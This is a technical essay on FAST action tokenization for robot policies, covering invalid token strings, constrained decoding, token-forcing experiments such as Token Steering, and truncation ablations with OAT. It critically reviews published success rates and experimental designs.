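In *Action Decoding Errors*, a discussion on the tokenizer's Hugging Face page, the user kiddyna reported a string of 12 tokens that expanded to 33 coefficients when the decoder needed 35. The policy had learned from demonstrations of LIBERO's spatial tasks and still made such errors occasionally after 40,000 training steps. A Physical Intelligence representative replied that "occasional errors are fine" and that the company sees them too. The representative added that models typically learn to produce the right length within a few thousand steps, and that most strings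 from a trained model should be valid.

Another user in the discussion, working with five-step chunks, counted at least three or four failures in a 500-step episode, and sometimes more than ten. The company's representative called this "a bit much". If the robot executed every chunk in full, each episode had 100 chunks, so roughly 3% to 4% of them failed in a good episode and over 10% in a bad one.

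These reports are compatible with Zhan and colleagues' figures because small error rates per token compound over a string. If a string has 30 tokens and each has an independent 0.1% chance of making the total wrong, 3% of strings would be invalid. At 6% per token, 84% would be invalid. Real errors are not independent, and two can cancel, but a policy that predicts 94% of its tokens correctly could plausibly fail as often as the bucket-stacking policy did.

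### Why the rates differ so much

No one seems to have published a count of invalid strings for a large pretrained policy, so the nearest evidence is how well FAST policies perform their tasks. Four papers report results for FAST on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), a set of ten long simulated tasks. One of them, *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), adapts π0-FAST, Physical Intelligence's large FAST policy.

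| Source | Policy | FAST vocabulary | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | four-layer network | 1,024 entries, fitted to the benchmark | 21.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | four-layer network | 1,024 entries | 23.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | π0-FAST, a pretrained VLA | general-purpose | 77.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | G0.5, a pretrained VLA | general-purpose | 91.2% |

The small networks have about five million parameters, while the VLAs are far larger and were pretrained on other data. The upper and lower halves of the table differ in policy size, pretraining and tokenizer vocabulary, so the gap of more than 50 points cannot be attributed to any one of them.

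A low success rate also doesn't mean that decoding failed. Binned strings always decode, yet small binned policies did even worse on the same tasks, with success rates of 12.1% in Zhan and colleagues' tests and 14.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests. In the bucket-stacking trials, the FAST policy, a binned policy and a diffusion policy that uses no tokens each failed all 20 attempts.

The RoboCasa results are a stronger hint that invalid strings make these small policies fail more often. The robot has 12 command dimensions, so a 32-step chunk needs 384 coefficients. FAST used about 70 tokens per chunk, more than on any other benchmark. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, FAST succeeded in 4.6% of episodes and binning in 40.1%. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap on the same four tasks, with 13.2% for FAST and 27.7% for binning. Decoding failures could explain these gaps, since a longer string has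 more chances to contain an error. The gaps also fit the simpler explanation that frequency coefficients are hard for a small network to predict.

Physical Intelligence's representative attributed frequent errors to a narrow training set or a change in the robot's surroundings since data collection. A narrow training set is a plausible cause for the bucket-stacking policy, since its dataset had only 90 demonstrations of one task. A change in surroundings is unlikely, because the policy's test observations came from the same batch of demonstrations as its training data.

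The tokenizer could also contribute. In the same Hugging Face discussion, a user who had trained a tokenizer on 2,000 samples complained that one wrong token in a string of 20 was enough to stop it decoding. That can happen with any FAST vocabulary, though, and the company's reply did not say whether retrained ones fail more often. Chunk length may also matter. *Best Practice for the FAST Tokenizer*, a user's guide, warns of large decoding errors when a 50-step chunk is tokenized on LIBERO, where one second of motion is ten steps. Shorter chunks seem safe. Lee and colleagues cut the chunk from one second to 400 milliseconds and reconstructed demonstrations about as accurately as the original FAST work had.

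Policy size and pretraining seem the more likely causes, because the small networks also struggled with binned strings, which don't use FAST's vocabulary or decoder. The usual training loss compares one token at a time with the demonstration and has no term for the total number of coefficients, so a policy learns to produce the right number only as a by-product of predicting tokens well. Training the same network once with a fitted vocabulary and once with the general-purpose one, then counting the invalid strings from each, would separate the policy's effect from the tokenizer's. The invalid strings can be counted using recorded observations, as in Zhan and colleagues' check, without a robot.

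### What the robot does when decoding fails

When a token sequence fails to decode, the released tokenizer prints a warning and returns a chunk of zeros. Physical Intelligence's representative wrote in the Hugging Face discussion that the robot then usually moves only a tiny bit and that the next prediction is often valid. The movement should be small when the commands are velocities or small position increments, but if they are target positions, a chunk of zeros may send the arm far from its current position.

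Lee and colleagues report that when decoding fails, π0-FAST by default outputs actions computed from dataset statistics. This may be the same fallback at a later stage of processing. Converting a normalized zero back into physical units gives the midpoint between the two percentiles of the training data, or the mean if the policy normalizes by mean and standard deviation.

A more lenient option, sometimes called soft decoding, is to pad a short list with zeros or truncate a long one. The company's representative explained how to do this and said it might work because the first tokens tend to be accurate and largely determine the overall shape of the movement, while errors accumulate in the later ones. The company nevertheless declined to add it to the released code, because a bad prediction "can send your robot flying". The eight-coefficient example shows how this can happen, because the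 count went wrong in the first token.

In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Liu and colleagues state that their small FAST policies used strict decoding, which rejects invalid strings. On a real arm, the FAST policy still moved unstably and too aggressively, completing 8 of 20 trials with a ball and 6 of 20 with cups. Rejected strings do not move the arm, so some strings that did decode were probably poor predictions too.

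The software could also sample again until it gets a valid string. At the rate Zhan and colleagues measured, this would take about eight attempts per chunk if every attempt had the same chance of success. Some observations would probably need many more. Retrying does not help when the software always picks the most probable token, because it produces the same invalid string each time.

A decoding failure can serve as a useful warning. A Physical Intelligence representative said decoding errors are usually a sign that the robot is in a situation unlike its training data. A total decoder, which accepts every token sequence, would turn an equally flawed sequence into motion without any warning. However, many errors don't cause a decoding failure, because a wrong token with the right number of coefficients decodes normally.

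### Generating only valid strings

Lee and colleagues needed to rule out invalid strings because their policy computes the next movement while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If the new string takes too long to compute or does not decode, the arm runs out of commands and stops. Every string therefore needed exactly the right number of coefficients and no more than a fixed number of tokens.

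Constrained decoding blocks any token that would make it impossible to reach exactly C = H × D coefficients within B tokens. It treats the task as a version of the coin-change problem, in which someone must pay an exact amount with a limited number of coins. Each token v is a coin worth C_v coefficients.

Before the robot starts, the software fills in a table T. The entry T[i, c] is 1 if some choice of at most i tokens adds up to exactly c coefficients, and 0 otherwise. With no tokens, the only possible total is zero, so T[0, 0] = 1 and the rest of that row is 0. Each later row follows from the one before:

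T[i, c] = T[i − 1, c] OR (T[i − 1, c − C_v] for any token v)

where entries with a negative total count as 0. In words, i tokens are enough for c coefficients if i − 1 tokens were already enough, or if some token can supply the last C_v coefficients and i − 1 tokens can supply the others.

Suppose the eight-coefficient chunk has a limit of three tokens and a vocabulary in which every token stands for either two or three coefficients. The table is then

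| Tokens left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

During generation, the software keeps a running total of the coefficients so far. At step j it blocks token v if

T[B − j, C − (coefficients so far) − C_v] = 0

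which means that the remaining tokens could not supply the remaining coefficients. In the example, the first token can have either length. If the policy picks one that stands for two coefficients, six remain. Another token of length two would leave four coefficients for a single token, and T[1, 4] is 0, so the software blocks every token of length two. The policy has to choose a token of length three, and then another.

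The real tables are small. For LIBERO, Lee and colleagues decoded four steps of seven commands at a time, or 28 coefficients, with a limit of 11 tokens. That gives 12 × 29 = 348 entries. The tables are quick to fill in because tokens of the same length are interchangeable, so the calculation considers each length only once. Checking a candidate token then takes a single lookup. The limit of 11 tokens covered 99% of demonstrated chunks and kept generation to about 183 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, well within the 400 milliseconds of movement in each chunk.

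#### Counting coefficients in bytes

C_v is hard to find because the tokenizer can split a coefficient between two tokens. The FAST paper describes ordinary byte-pair encoding, which would merge whole coefficients, but Lee and colleagues found that the released code merges bytes. The code represents each whole-number coefficient as a text character and stores the characters in UTF-8, which uses one byte for the first 128 characters and two or more for the others, so a merge can include only some of a coefficient's bytes.

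Character 200, for example, consists of the bytes 195 and 136. If one token ends with 195 and the next begins with 136, neither token contains the whole character, so counting the characters in each token separately would give the wrong count.

Lee and colleagues solve this by counting only the bytes that begin a character and skipping UTF-8 continuation bytes, which all lie between 128 and 191. They therefore count the coefficient toward the token ending in 195, not the one beginning with 136. A token containing only continuation bytes has a length of zero.

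This rule gives the right coefficient count for well-formed text but does not check that the text is well formed. If an edit puts a different token after the one ending in byte 195, that byte still counts as one coefficient even though the character's second byte is missing. Text decoders often replace such fragments with a special character numbered 65,533. If the tokenizer read that number as a coefficient, the resulting command would be enormous. Anyone who edits FAST tokens should therefore check the values of the decoded coefficients as well as their count.

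#### What the constraint changes

Lee and colleagues removed constrained decoding from a policy tested on LIBERO but kept the limit of 11 tokens. In both versions the policy generated four strings and used the most probable one, but without the constraint it could choose only among those that decoded, and it succeeded less often. So even a large pretrained policy produces enough invalid strings to affect its performance, at least under a tight limit. Some of the loss may come from good strings that needed a twelfth token.

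The constraint guarantees a chunk of the right shape, but not a good movement. If the count has already gone wrong, the software may block every token to which the policy assigns high probability, so the policy has to finish the chunk with tokens it would rarely generate. An implausible replacement token in an experiment poses the same problem.

Constrained decoding also gives different results from sampling until a string decodes. Suppose a policy gives two first tokens, A and B, equal probability, and completes a valid string 90% of the time after A but 10% of the time after B. If the software discards invalid strings, 90% of the remaining strings start with A. If it blocks only tokens that make a valid string impossible, half the strings start with A and half with B, because both tokens can lead to a valid string. Liu and colleagues point out that padding, truncation, rejection and constrained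 decoding each change what the policy's output means, so results from FAST policies that handle invalid strings differently are not directly comparable.

A tokenizer's design can make valid completion easier to guarantee. ActionCodec2, proposed by Dong and colleagues, keeps a separate token for every value of every command dimension alongside its merged tokens, so any valid partial string can be finished by filling in the missing values one at a time. FAST's single-coefficient tokens play a similar role, but finishing a chunk with them can take more tokens than a tight limit allows.

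### Choosing edits that decode

In decode-only edits, discarding random replacements that fail to decode skews any average towards the early tokens, because they have more replacements of the right length. If 300 of the 1,024 vocabulary entries match the length of the first token and none matches the length of the last, the average includes about 29% of the edits to the first token and none of the edits to the last.

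Repairing failed edits automatically is worse, because the repair can have a larger effect than the edit. In the eight-coefficient example, the new token gave the same values as the old one for the two coefficients it covered but dropped a single zero, so all of the change came from the resulting shift. The squared difference between the padded chunk and the original is 6.64, more than the 5.48 from replacing the entire original chunk with zeros. An experimenter who looked only at the motion would wrongly conclude that the first token has an enormous effect.

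The released tokenizer's fallback produces a different false result. It returns the same chunk of zeros for every invalid edit, so the measured effect is the size of the original movement. Tokens in fast reaches would therefore seem much more influential than tokens in slow ones. The only sign of the failure is a warning message. The Hugging Face page lists a discussion titled "Stop the warning of error Decoding tokens", so at least one user wanted to remove it.

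Choosing replacements of the same length from the start avoids both problems. The experimenter groups the vocabulary by C_v, draws the same number of replacements for each position from the matching group, and checks that the edited bytes still form valid characters. Each position then counts equally. Positions with no same-length replacement still drop out, so the experimenter should report how many there were and where in the string they fell.

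The restriction also excludes some of the most interesting alternatives, those the policy might well have generated. For example, if the policy's first choice at a position stands for three coefficients and its second choice for four, a length-matched test can't try the second choice.

An experimenter can remove a token's information without a replacement token by expanding the string into its list of coefficients, setting the ones the token covered to zero, and decoding the list. This works for every position, including those with no match in the vocabulary, as long as no coefficient is split between two tokens. It does not work for an edit with continuation, because the policy takes tokens as input rather than coefficients and needs a token string to continue from.

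If the policy generates the rest of the string after an edit, the new token doesn't have to match the old one in length. If it is one coefficient shorter, later tokens can make up the difference. But a policy that often produces strings of the wrong length will also do so after an edit, so the experimenter has to measure the failure rate with and without the edit. Suppose an edit raises the share of invalid strings from 5% to 40%. Discarding the failures would leave mostly the continuations in which the policy adjusted to the new token, which would understate the edit's effect. The increase in failures should therefore be reported as part of that effect.

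With constrained decoding, no continuation has to be discarded as long as a valid sequence can still be completed after the edit. If the same table gives T[B − i, C − (coefficients so far) − C_v] = 0 for the token forced at step i, no continuation can succeed. For a fair comparison, the constraint has to apply to the original runs too. Recording how much of the policy's probability the software blocks at each step is also useful, because a continuation with 2% blocked is close to what the policy would have produced anyway, while the motion with 80% blocked reflects the constraint more than the edited token.

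## Forcing tokens on a real robot

Chan and Kao tested edits with continuation on a physical arm. Their method, Token Steering, lets a person nudge a policy from a keyboard. Software converts each key press into FAST tokens, inserts a few into the policy's string and lets the policy write the rest. They built it to make robots easier to control, particularly for people with limited movement, rather than to measure what one token does. But they varied the number and position of the forced tokens in their experiments, and in one condition they forced only one.

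### From a key press to a token string

The keyboard offers six directions: left, right, forward, back, up and down. The software represents the chosen direction as a list of six numbers, u, and multiplies it by a speed m to get a velocity for the gripper, v = mu. It then works out how fast each joint has to turn:

q̇ = J(q)⁺ v

Here q is the current joint positions, and the matrix J(q), called the Jacobian, describes how the gripper moves when each joint turns. The arm has seven joints and the gripper's velocity has six components, so different combinations of joint speeds can produce the same movement. The pseudoinverse J(q)⁺ selects the combination with the smallest sum of squared speeds.

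The software pads this joint velocity to the length of a chunk and encodes it with FAST, which gives a complete token string for moving in the chosen direction. Only part of this steering string reaches the policy. A window of w tokens, starting at position b, replaces whatever the policy would have written there:

- At positions b to b + w − 1, the software forces the steering token from the same position.
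- At every other position, the policy samples its own token as usual.

With b = 0 and w = 2, the string begins with two forced steering tokens, and the policy generates the rest. With b = 2, the policy generates two tokens before the steering tokens.

Chan and Kao used π0-FAST trained on DROID, with no further training, on a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper. One camera stood behind the arm and another sat at the wrist. Each chunk had ten steps of eight commands, seven for the joints and one for the gripper, which makes 80 coefficients. The policy's strings were 8 to 36 tokens long, including two that mark the end.

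They do not explain how the padding works, but the software most likely repeats the same velocity at all ten steps. The cosine transform then puts the whole movement into frequency 0, since a constant command contains no other wave. Suppose a press of the left key needs only the base joint and the last wrist joint, each at 0.5 in normalized units, while the other joints stay at 0 and the gripper stays open at −1. With the scale in the released tokenizer, the first eight coefficients are

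16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 16, −32

and the other 72 are all zero. The first few steering tokens would then contain everything that distinguishes left from right, and the later ones would contain only zeros.

### Two tokens are enough to choose a block

In the first experiment, Chan and Kao placed a bowl directly under the gripper and four coloured blocks to the left of the bowl, to the right, in front and behind. The instruction, "pick up the block and place it in the bowl", could refer to any of the blocks. They forced the first one, two, four or six tokens of a steering string for motion towards one block at 1 metre per second for one second, and recorded whether the arm picked up and placed that block.

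| Forced tokens | Intended block taken | Path efficiency | Path length relative to a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 | about 1.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 | about 1.7 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 | about 1.8 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from the gripper to the block divided by the distance the gripper travelled. (An appendix defines it over the whole trial, but a successful trial ends above the bowl, close to where it began, which would make the ratio nearly zero.)

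Chan and Kao do not give the number of trials. The smallest number that fits all four percentages is 16 per window size, or four for each direction. If the forced tokens had no effect and the directions were balanced, the arm would take the intended block in at most about a quarter of trials. Chance would be very unlikely to produce 16 successes in 16 trials, so forcing two tokens clearly changed where the arm went.

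Larger windows made the route less direct, and the arm tended to overshoot the block. Chan and Kao conclude that the policy can refine the movement less when the keyboard supplies more of the string. The decoder's formula suggests a more specific explanation. If the forced tokens cover the frequency-0 coefficients of all seven joints, the key press fixes every joint's average velocity over the chunk. The policy's remaining tokens can change when the arm moves but not how far it gets by the end of the chunk. With two forced tokens, the policy probably still sets the average velocities of several joints and can use them to stop at the block. This explanation is an inference, and it applies fully only if the robot executes all ten steps.

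The arm moved less than commanded, though. At 1 metre per second for a second, the gripper would travel a metre. With a block 25 centimetres away and six forced tokens, its path averaged only about 44 centimetres. The policy's own tokens or a speed limit in the robot's controller may have reduced the movement.

The efficiency figures also cover only successful trials. For a single forced token, that would be about six of 16 trials, and in some of them the policy may have been heading for the intended block anyway. The figure of 0.724 could therefore be close to the policy's efficiency without steering, which Chan and Kao do not report.

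### The result for one token

Chan and Kao take the 38% to mean that the first token does not contain enough information about direction. But if each of the 16 trials had a one-in-four chance of matching by luck, six or more would match about 19% of the time, so the result would also be compatible with the forced token having no effect on the choice of block.

That calculation depends on how the policy behaves when nobody forces a token. Suppose it always reaches for the left block. With four trials per direction, exactly four of the 16 would then match by coincidence, and six matches would mean the token had redirected the arm at least twice. A bias this strong is plausible, because in a later experiment the same policy reliably picked the wrong object for two instructions. Trials without forcing would show whether the 38% match rate is an effect or a coincidence, but Chan and Kao report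 none for this experiment.

The choice of block is also a coarse measure. A forced token could shift the arm's path by several centimetres without sending it to a different block. But the ambiguous instruction made the choice easy to influence, since any of four blocks was acceptable and a small effect could determine which one the arm approached. The 38% and 100% figures don't measure how much the motion changed. An experimenter could measure that by starting the arm from the same position with and without the forced token and comparing the paths.

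The forcing also wasn't strictly a single edit. At DROID's 15 commands per second, one second spans at least two ten-step chunks, or three if the robot executes only five steps of each. If the software forced the token throughout that second, as the description suggests, it edited two or more strings, and the policy received new camera images in between. The 38% is therefore probably the closed-loop effect of a repeated edit, and the effect of one edit to one chunk remains unmeasured.

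Separate results for each direction would help to explain the failure. The first coefficient in the list sets the average velocity of the base joint, which swings the arm from side to side. If the first token covers only that coefficient, it should be useful for choosing between the left and right blocks, but for the blocks in front and behind it would only keep the arm from swinging. A token that also covers the shoulder joint would help with those blocks too. Chan and Kao combine all the directions into one percentage, so we can't tell from their results which case applies.

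They also don't report a decode-only comparison for either one token or two. Such a comparison would show how much of the turn towards the block comes directly from the forced coefficients and how much comes from the policy. The policy might respond to a leftward base joint by choosing leftward values for the other joints too.

### Do low-frequency tokens carry the direction?

The next experiment kept the same bowl and blocks and always forced two tokens, but moved the start of the window from position 0 to positions 1, 2 and 3. At position 0, the arm took the intended block in every trial. Chan and Kao report on their project page that this rate fell to 12% as the window moved later. The policy still put a block in the bowl, but the steering had little effect on which block it picked.

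Chan and Kao conclude that low-frequency tokens set the overall direction and high-frequency tokens only refine the movement. The typical sizes of FAST's coefficients make this plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the same drop could occur without any difference between frequencies.

The windows may never have reached the high frequencies. With eight command dimensions, the first eight coefficients all belong to frequency 0 and the next eight to frequency 1. The experiment covered the first five tokens (positions 0 to 4). In the policy's longest strings, 34 action tokens encode 80 coefficients, or about 2.4 each on average, so five tokens would end partway through frequency 1. They might cover even less, because the long runs of zeros that compress best are at the end of the list. In a short string, five tokens cover more coefficients. Chan and Kao do not report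 which coefficients the forced tokens covered, so some of their "high-frequency" windows may have consisted largely of frequency-0 coefficients.

In that case, the order of the joints could explain the result. The commands run from the base joint to the wrist and then the gripper. Turning the base or the shoulder moves the gripper across the table, while turning the last wrist joint mostly rotates it in place. Forcing the first two tokens may set the joints that determine which block the arm approaches, and forcing the fourth and fifth may set the wrist.

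The later steering tokens may also have contained no information about direction. If the software repeats one velocity for the whole chunk, every coefficient after the eighth is zero whichever key the user pressed, so forcing those zeros cannot favour one block over another. A test of whether high-frequency tokens can steer the arm would need steering strings that differ at high frequencies for different directions.

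Misalignment is a further problem, because FAST tokens vary in length. A forced token comes from a certain position in the steering string, but it takes effect wherever the policy's own earlier tokens happen to end. Suppose the steering string from the left-key example splits its first eight coefficients into these tokens:

(16, 0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 16), (−32)

The third token holds the values for joints 6 and 7, and the fourth holds the value for the gripper. Now suppose forcing starts at position 2 and the policy's own first two tokens cover three coefficients, not five. The forced tokens then take effect two places too early:

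| Coefficient at frequency 0 | Intended by the steering string | In the combined string |
|---|---|---|
| Joint 4 | 0 | 0 (forced) |
| Joint 5 | 0 | 16 (forced) |
| Joint 6 | 0 | −32 (forced) |
| Joint 7 | 16 | chosen by the policy |
| Gripper | −32 | chosen by the policy |

The command to keep the gripper open has become a command to turn joint 6 at about the limit of its usual range. A window that starts at position 0 cannot be misaligned, because no tokens precede it. The experiment therefore compares a window that is always aligned with later windows that may not be. The arm completed the task wherever the window started, so any misaligned commands must have been mild or brief enough for the policy to recover from them.

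Even if a later window is perfectly aligned, the policy may already have set the average velocities of the base and shoulder joints when forcing starts at position 3. If those velocities move the arm toward the right-hand block, forcing a wrist velocity will not change that. The drop to 12% would then reflect the order in which the policy makes its choices.

These explanations are inferred from how FAST works, and more than one could be true. A rate of 12% would be two of 16 trials, and chance alone would give about four, so the latest window had no detectable influence on the choice of block.

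A better experiment would force known coefficients rather than token positions. The released tokenizer can usually write a single coefficient as its own token, so an experimenter could force the base joint's coefficient at frequency 0 in some trials and at frequency 1 in others, changing it by the same number of units each time. Joint order and alignment would no longer differ between the two conditions, although the policy might rarely have seen coefficients written separately in training. The policy would still choose its frequency-0 coefficients before its frequency-1 coefficients, so it would be useful to also decode the same edits without letting the policy continue from them.

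### How the policy continues after forced tokens

Forcing tokens that the policy did not choose might push it into a state where it repeats one stereotyped movement regardless of the scene. To check for this, Chan and Kao scattered blocks at random in 20 scenes and forced two tokens in each of four directions, for 80 trials in total. They then measured the entropy of the policy's probabilities at each later token:

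H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible tokens

The entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads its probability over more options.

Entropy was fairly low at the third token, immediately after the two forced ones, then rose sharply at the fourth and fell again later in the string. Strings that began with the same two forced tokens also continued differently in different scenes. Chan and Kao conclude that forcing takes the policy outside its usual distribution only briefly and does not stop it from adapting.

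The variety between scenes is good evidence that the policy still used its camera images. The entropy curve is harder to interpret because there is no curve for strings without forced tokens to compare it with. Entropy may follow the same pattern in ordinary FAST strings, where some positions are easier to predict than others. High entropy can also mean that the policy is predicting poorly, not that several good movements are available. Different tokens can also decode to similar motion, so the arm's motion may vary less than the strings do.

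Entropy after the window also doesn't show how implausible the forced tokens were. A direct measure would be the probability that the policy gave each forced token before the software inserted it. This probability would probably vary a lot between trials, because a left-pointing token is likely when the policy was already going to move left and unlikely when it was going to move right. If steering failed mainly when the forced token had a low probability, the 38% for single tokens would reflect the policy's resistance to unlikely tokens as much as the information in the first token. Forced strings can also end with the wrong number of coefficients, and Chan and Kao do not say how often this happened.

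### Redirecting the arm to the right object

The clearest evidence that forced tokens change behaviour comes from an experiment with a baseline. Chan and Kao placed a blue cube, a green cube, a long blue block and a long green block around the bowl, and named one of them in each instruction. Without steering, the policy always picked the wrong object when they asked for the green cube or the long blue block. When they forced two tokens towards the correct object at 0.5 metres per second, the policy succeeded every time on both instructions. The experiment had 40 trials, or ten per instruction if they were divided evenly.

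The policy handled the grasp and the placement itself, so the forced tokens redirected the arm without disrupting the rest of the task. They also overrode a preference that the written instruction had failed to change. When the instruction was ambiguous, the forced tokens may only have had to settle a choice between objects the policy was about equally likely to pick. Someone still had to know which object was correct and steer the arm towards it.

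Fewer than 25% of the tokens in these trajectories were steering tokens, which Chan and Kao present as a small intervention. But each string had at least eight tokens, so forcing two of them replaces at most a quarter of a string. The share would have stayed below 25% even if they had forced tokens in every chunk of a typical trial. The number of chunks they edited would better indicate how strong the intervention was.

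### Seven users and two household tasks

Chan and Kao then asked seven people to steer the robot through two longer tasks, after up to three practice trials per task. This time every key press forced four tokens at 0.5 metres per second, because the tasks needed a series of short bursts.

In the first task, the robot had to put a toy banana in an open drawer and close it. Without steering, it succeeded in 10.0% of trials. It sometimes jammed the drawer by pushing at a bad angle, pulled it out of its slot or failed to find it. With steering, the success rate rose to 72.5%, and the median time for successful trials fell from 74.0 to 42.0 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.003 for success and p = 0.020 for time). However, the unsteered median must come from few trials, because only 10% succeeded.

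The second task was to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate as temporary storage. The policy has no memory of earlier observations, so it cannot tell which sponge started where. Chan and Kao report that steering raised the success rate from 16.7% to 93.8%, but these figures measure average progress, because a trial earned a third of the score for each of the three sponge movements it completed. The policy on its own never finished a swap, and its 16.7% equals an average of half a movement per trial. With steering, between about 81% and 94% of trials ended in a full swap, depending on how the missing movements were distributed across trials.

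These results show that people can use forced tokens to get a robot through tasks it usually fails. They provide little evidence about the tokens themselves, because the users supplied knowledge that the policy lacked. The users watched the robot, remembered where the sponges had been and corrected mistakes as they happened. Any working set of controls would presumably produce part of the improvement.

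Chan and Kao argue that the policy also contributed, because the arm closed the drawer gently and they expect that a fixed velocity from a key press would have slammed it. This is consistent with the policy's later tokens softening the movement, but they did not have users close the drawer with the same keys and no policy. They also did not decode the policy's original string with only the steering tokens changed, which would have shown whether the softening came from the rewritten tokens.

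The method also reacts slowly, because a key press can affect only the next string the policy generates. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0-FAST took about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The delay was probably shorter in the Token Steering experiments, which used a newer card and shorter chunks, but users may still have had to press keys before seeing the effect of the previous press.

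### Steering other policies

There seems to be no published replication of Token Steering, and no comparable test of forced tokens on a policy with a different action tokenizer. The closest follow-up comes from the same laboratory and uses no action tokens during steering. In *Flow Control*, Kao, Chan and Wang (2026) steered π0.5, a VLA whose final component normally turns random noise into an action chunk in ten small steps. They replaced the noise with the joint movement for a key press, which the policy then turned into a chunk. In a study with 16 users, steering significantly raised success rates and shortened completion times.

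The same six directions can therefore steer a robot without any frequency-ordered tokens. Both methods put a rough version of the intended movement into the policy's generation process and let the policy finish it, so the success of Token Steering alone is not evidence that FAST tokens have a readable meaning. The relevant evidence comes from the two experiments with four blocks, which show how the effect varies with the number and position of the forced tokens.

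Kao and colleagues also ran a simple two-block test in which they steered only the arm's first joint, to make the results easier to interpret. A similar restriction would help with FAST, because a steering command for one joint would put the direction into a single frequency-0 coefficient, and the experimenter would know exactly which token contained it. Kao and colleagues also had users complete ten trials of each task by controlling the arm directly, a comparison missing from the Token Steering study.

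Lee and colleagues had a π0-FAST policy continue from given tokens for a different reason. Their robot keeps moving while the policy computes, so each new movement has to connect to the commands already queued. They encode the queued commands as a separate token string and give it to the policy, which then generates the next string. On DROID tasks, they saw the arm adjust its path just before contact even when its initial approach was poor, so the policy can evidently correct a movement it has been given as well as extend it.

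Lee and colleagues worked under much easier conditions than Token Steering did. The given tokens described a complete movement that the policy itself had usually produced, and the policy had been fine-tuned to continue from such strings. Token Steering interrupts a string partway through with tokens from another source, which π0-FAST was not trained to handle. Fine-tuning a policy on strings with forced tokens might make it follow them more reliably, but it would also change the policy, so the results would no longer show what a forced token does in the original one.

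## Dropping the later tokens

Truncation keeps the policy's own first tokens and discards the rest, whereas Token Steering fixes the first tokens and lets the policy generate the rest. Keeping the first K tokens of an eight-token string ablates tokens K + 1 to 8. An autoregressive policy chooses each token before the later ones exist, so truncation leaves the first K tokens unchanged and is a decode-only edit to the whole tail. In the published tests, the robot acts on truncated chunks throughout an episode, so the success rates measure the closed-loop effect of making this edit every time the policy plans.

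Most decoders cannot decode a sequence without its later tokens. FAST's decoder rejects a string with too few coefficients, and learned decoders usually need all their tokens. Two learned tokenizers, OAT and ReAT, are exceptions. They were designed to let policies stop early to save time (on LIBERO, stopping after one OAT token cuts the time per chunk from 27.4 to 10.5 milliseconds). Their tests were not meant to show what a token does, but they are still ablations of the later tokens.

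### How OAT copes without a tail

In Ordered Action Tokenization (OAT), Liu and colleagues feed the encoder a chunk of 32 commands and eight register tokens. Each register is a list of learned numbers that starts out the same for every chunk. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose positions exchange information through a mechanism called attention, which lets the registers collect information about the commands. The software then keeps only the registers.

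Each register becomes four numbers. Finite scalar quantization rounds the first to one of eight levels and each of the others to one of five, and each of the 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible combinations is one entry in the vocabulary. The decoder, another transformer, turns the eight tokens back into 32 commands.

Causal attention lets each register use all 32 commands and the registers before it, so register 3 can use registers 1 and 2 but not 4 to 8. Nested dropout adds a second restriction during training. For each chunk, the software picks a random number K, keeps the first K tokens and replaces the rest with a learned mask token. The decoder must still reproduce all 32 commands, and the loss is the squared error over the whole chunk.

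Liu and colleagues explain why this sorts the information in their July 2026 follow-up, *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*. Let ε(K) be the average error when the decoder gets only the first K tokens, and let Δᵢ = ε(i − 1) − ε(i) be the improvement from adding token i. Token i helps only when K is at least i, so the average loss over random values of K is

ε(0) − Σ P(K ≥ i) × Δᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, 8

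The follow-up draws K from the powers of two with equal probability, so with eight tokens K is 1, 2, 4 or 8. Token 1 is always kept, token 2 is kept three times in four, tokens 3 and 4 half the time, and tokens 5 to 8 a quarter of the time. Suppose one piece of information about a movement would reduce the error by 10 units and another by 2. Putting the larger one in token 1 and the smaller in token 2 lowers the average loss by 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 11.5. The reverse order lowers it by only 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5. Training therefore pushes the most useful information to the front. The order within tokens 5 to 8 doesn't affect the average loss, because those tokens are all kept equally often.

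When the tail is missing, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the training chunks whose strings begin with the same prefix. If those chunks end anywhere from two centimetres left of a cup to two centimetres right of it, the decoded movement ends in the middle. If half close the gripper at step 10 and half at step 14, the gripper command stays halfway between open and closed for four steps. A real decoder only approximates this average, but dropping the tail should generally produce a typical movement instead of a specific one.

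The learned mask resembles the least damaging constant that Li and Janson searched for in language models. OAT's training also adapts the decoder to the mask.

### Success with one, two, four and eight tokens

Liu and colleagues trained small policies on full strings and then tested them with different numbers of tokens, without retraining. The simulation results are success rates in percent, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1.6 points.

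| Tokens kept | LIBERO | RoboMimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | Real arm, ball | Real arm, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 50.8 | 11.3 | 47.7 | 7/20 | 3/20 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 50.3 | 11/20 | 9/20 |
| 4 | 46.4 | 65.3 | 19.5 | 51.7 | 13/20 | 12/20 |
| 8 | 56.3 | 73.1 | 24.4 | 54.6 | 16/20 | 16/20 |
| 8, no nested dropout | 35.2 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 48.5 | – | – |

A policy limited to one token does surprisingly well, reaching 87% of the full-length success rate on RoboCasa and 21% on LIBERO. It can only choose from 1,000 fixed movements, because OAT's decoder receives no camera images and always returns the same chunk for the same tokens.

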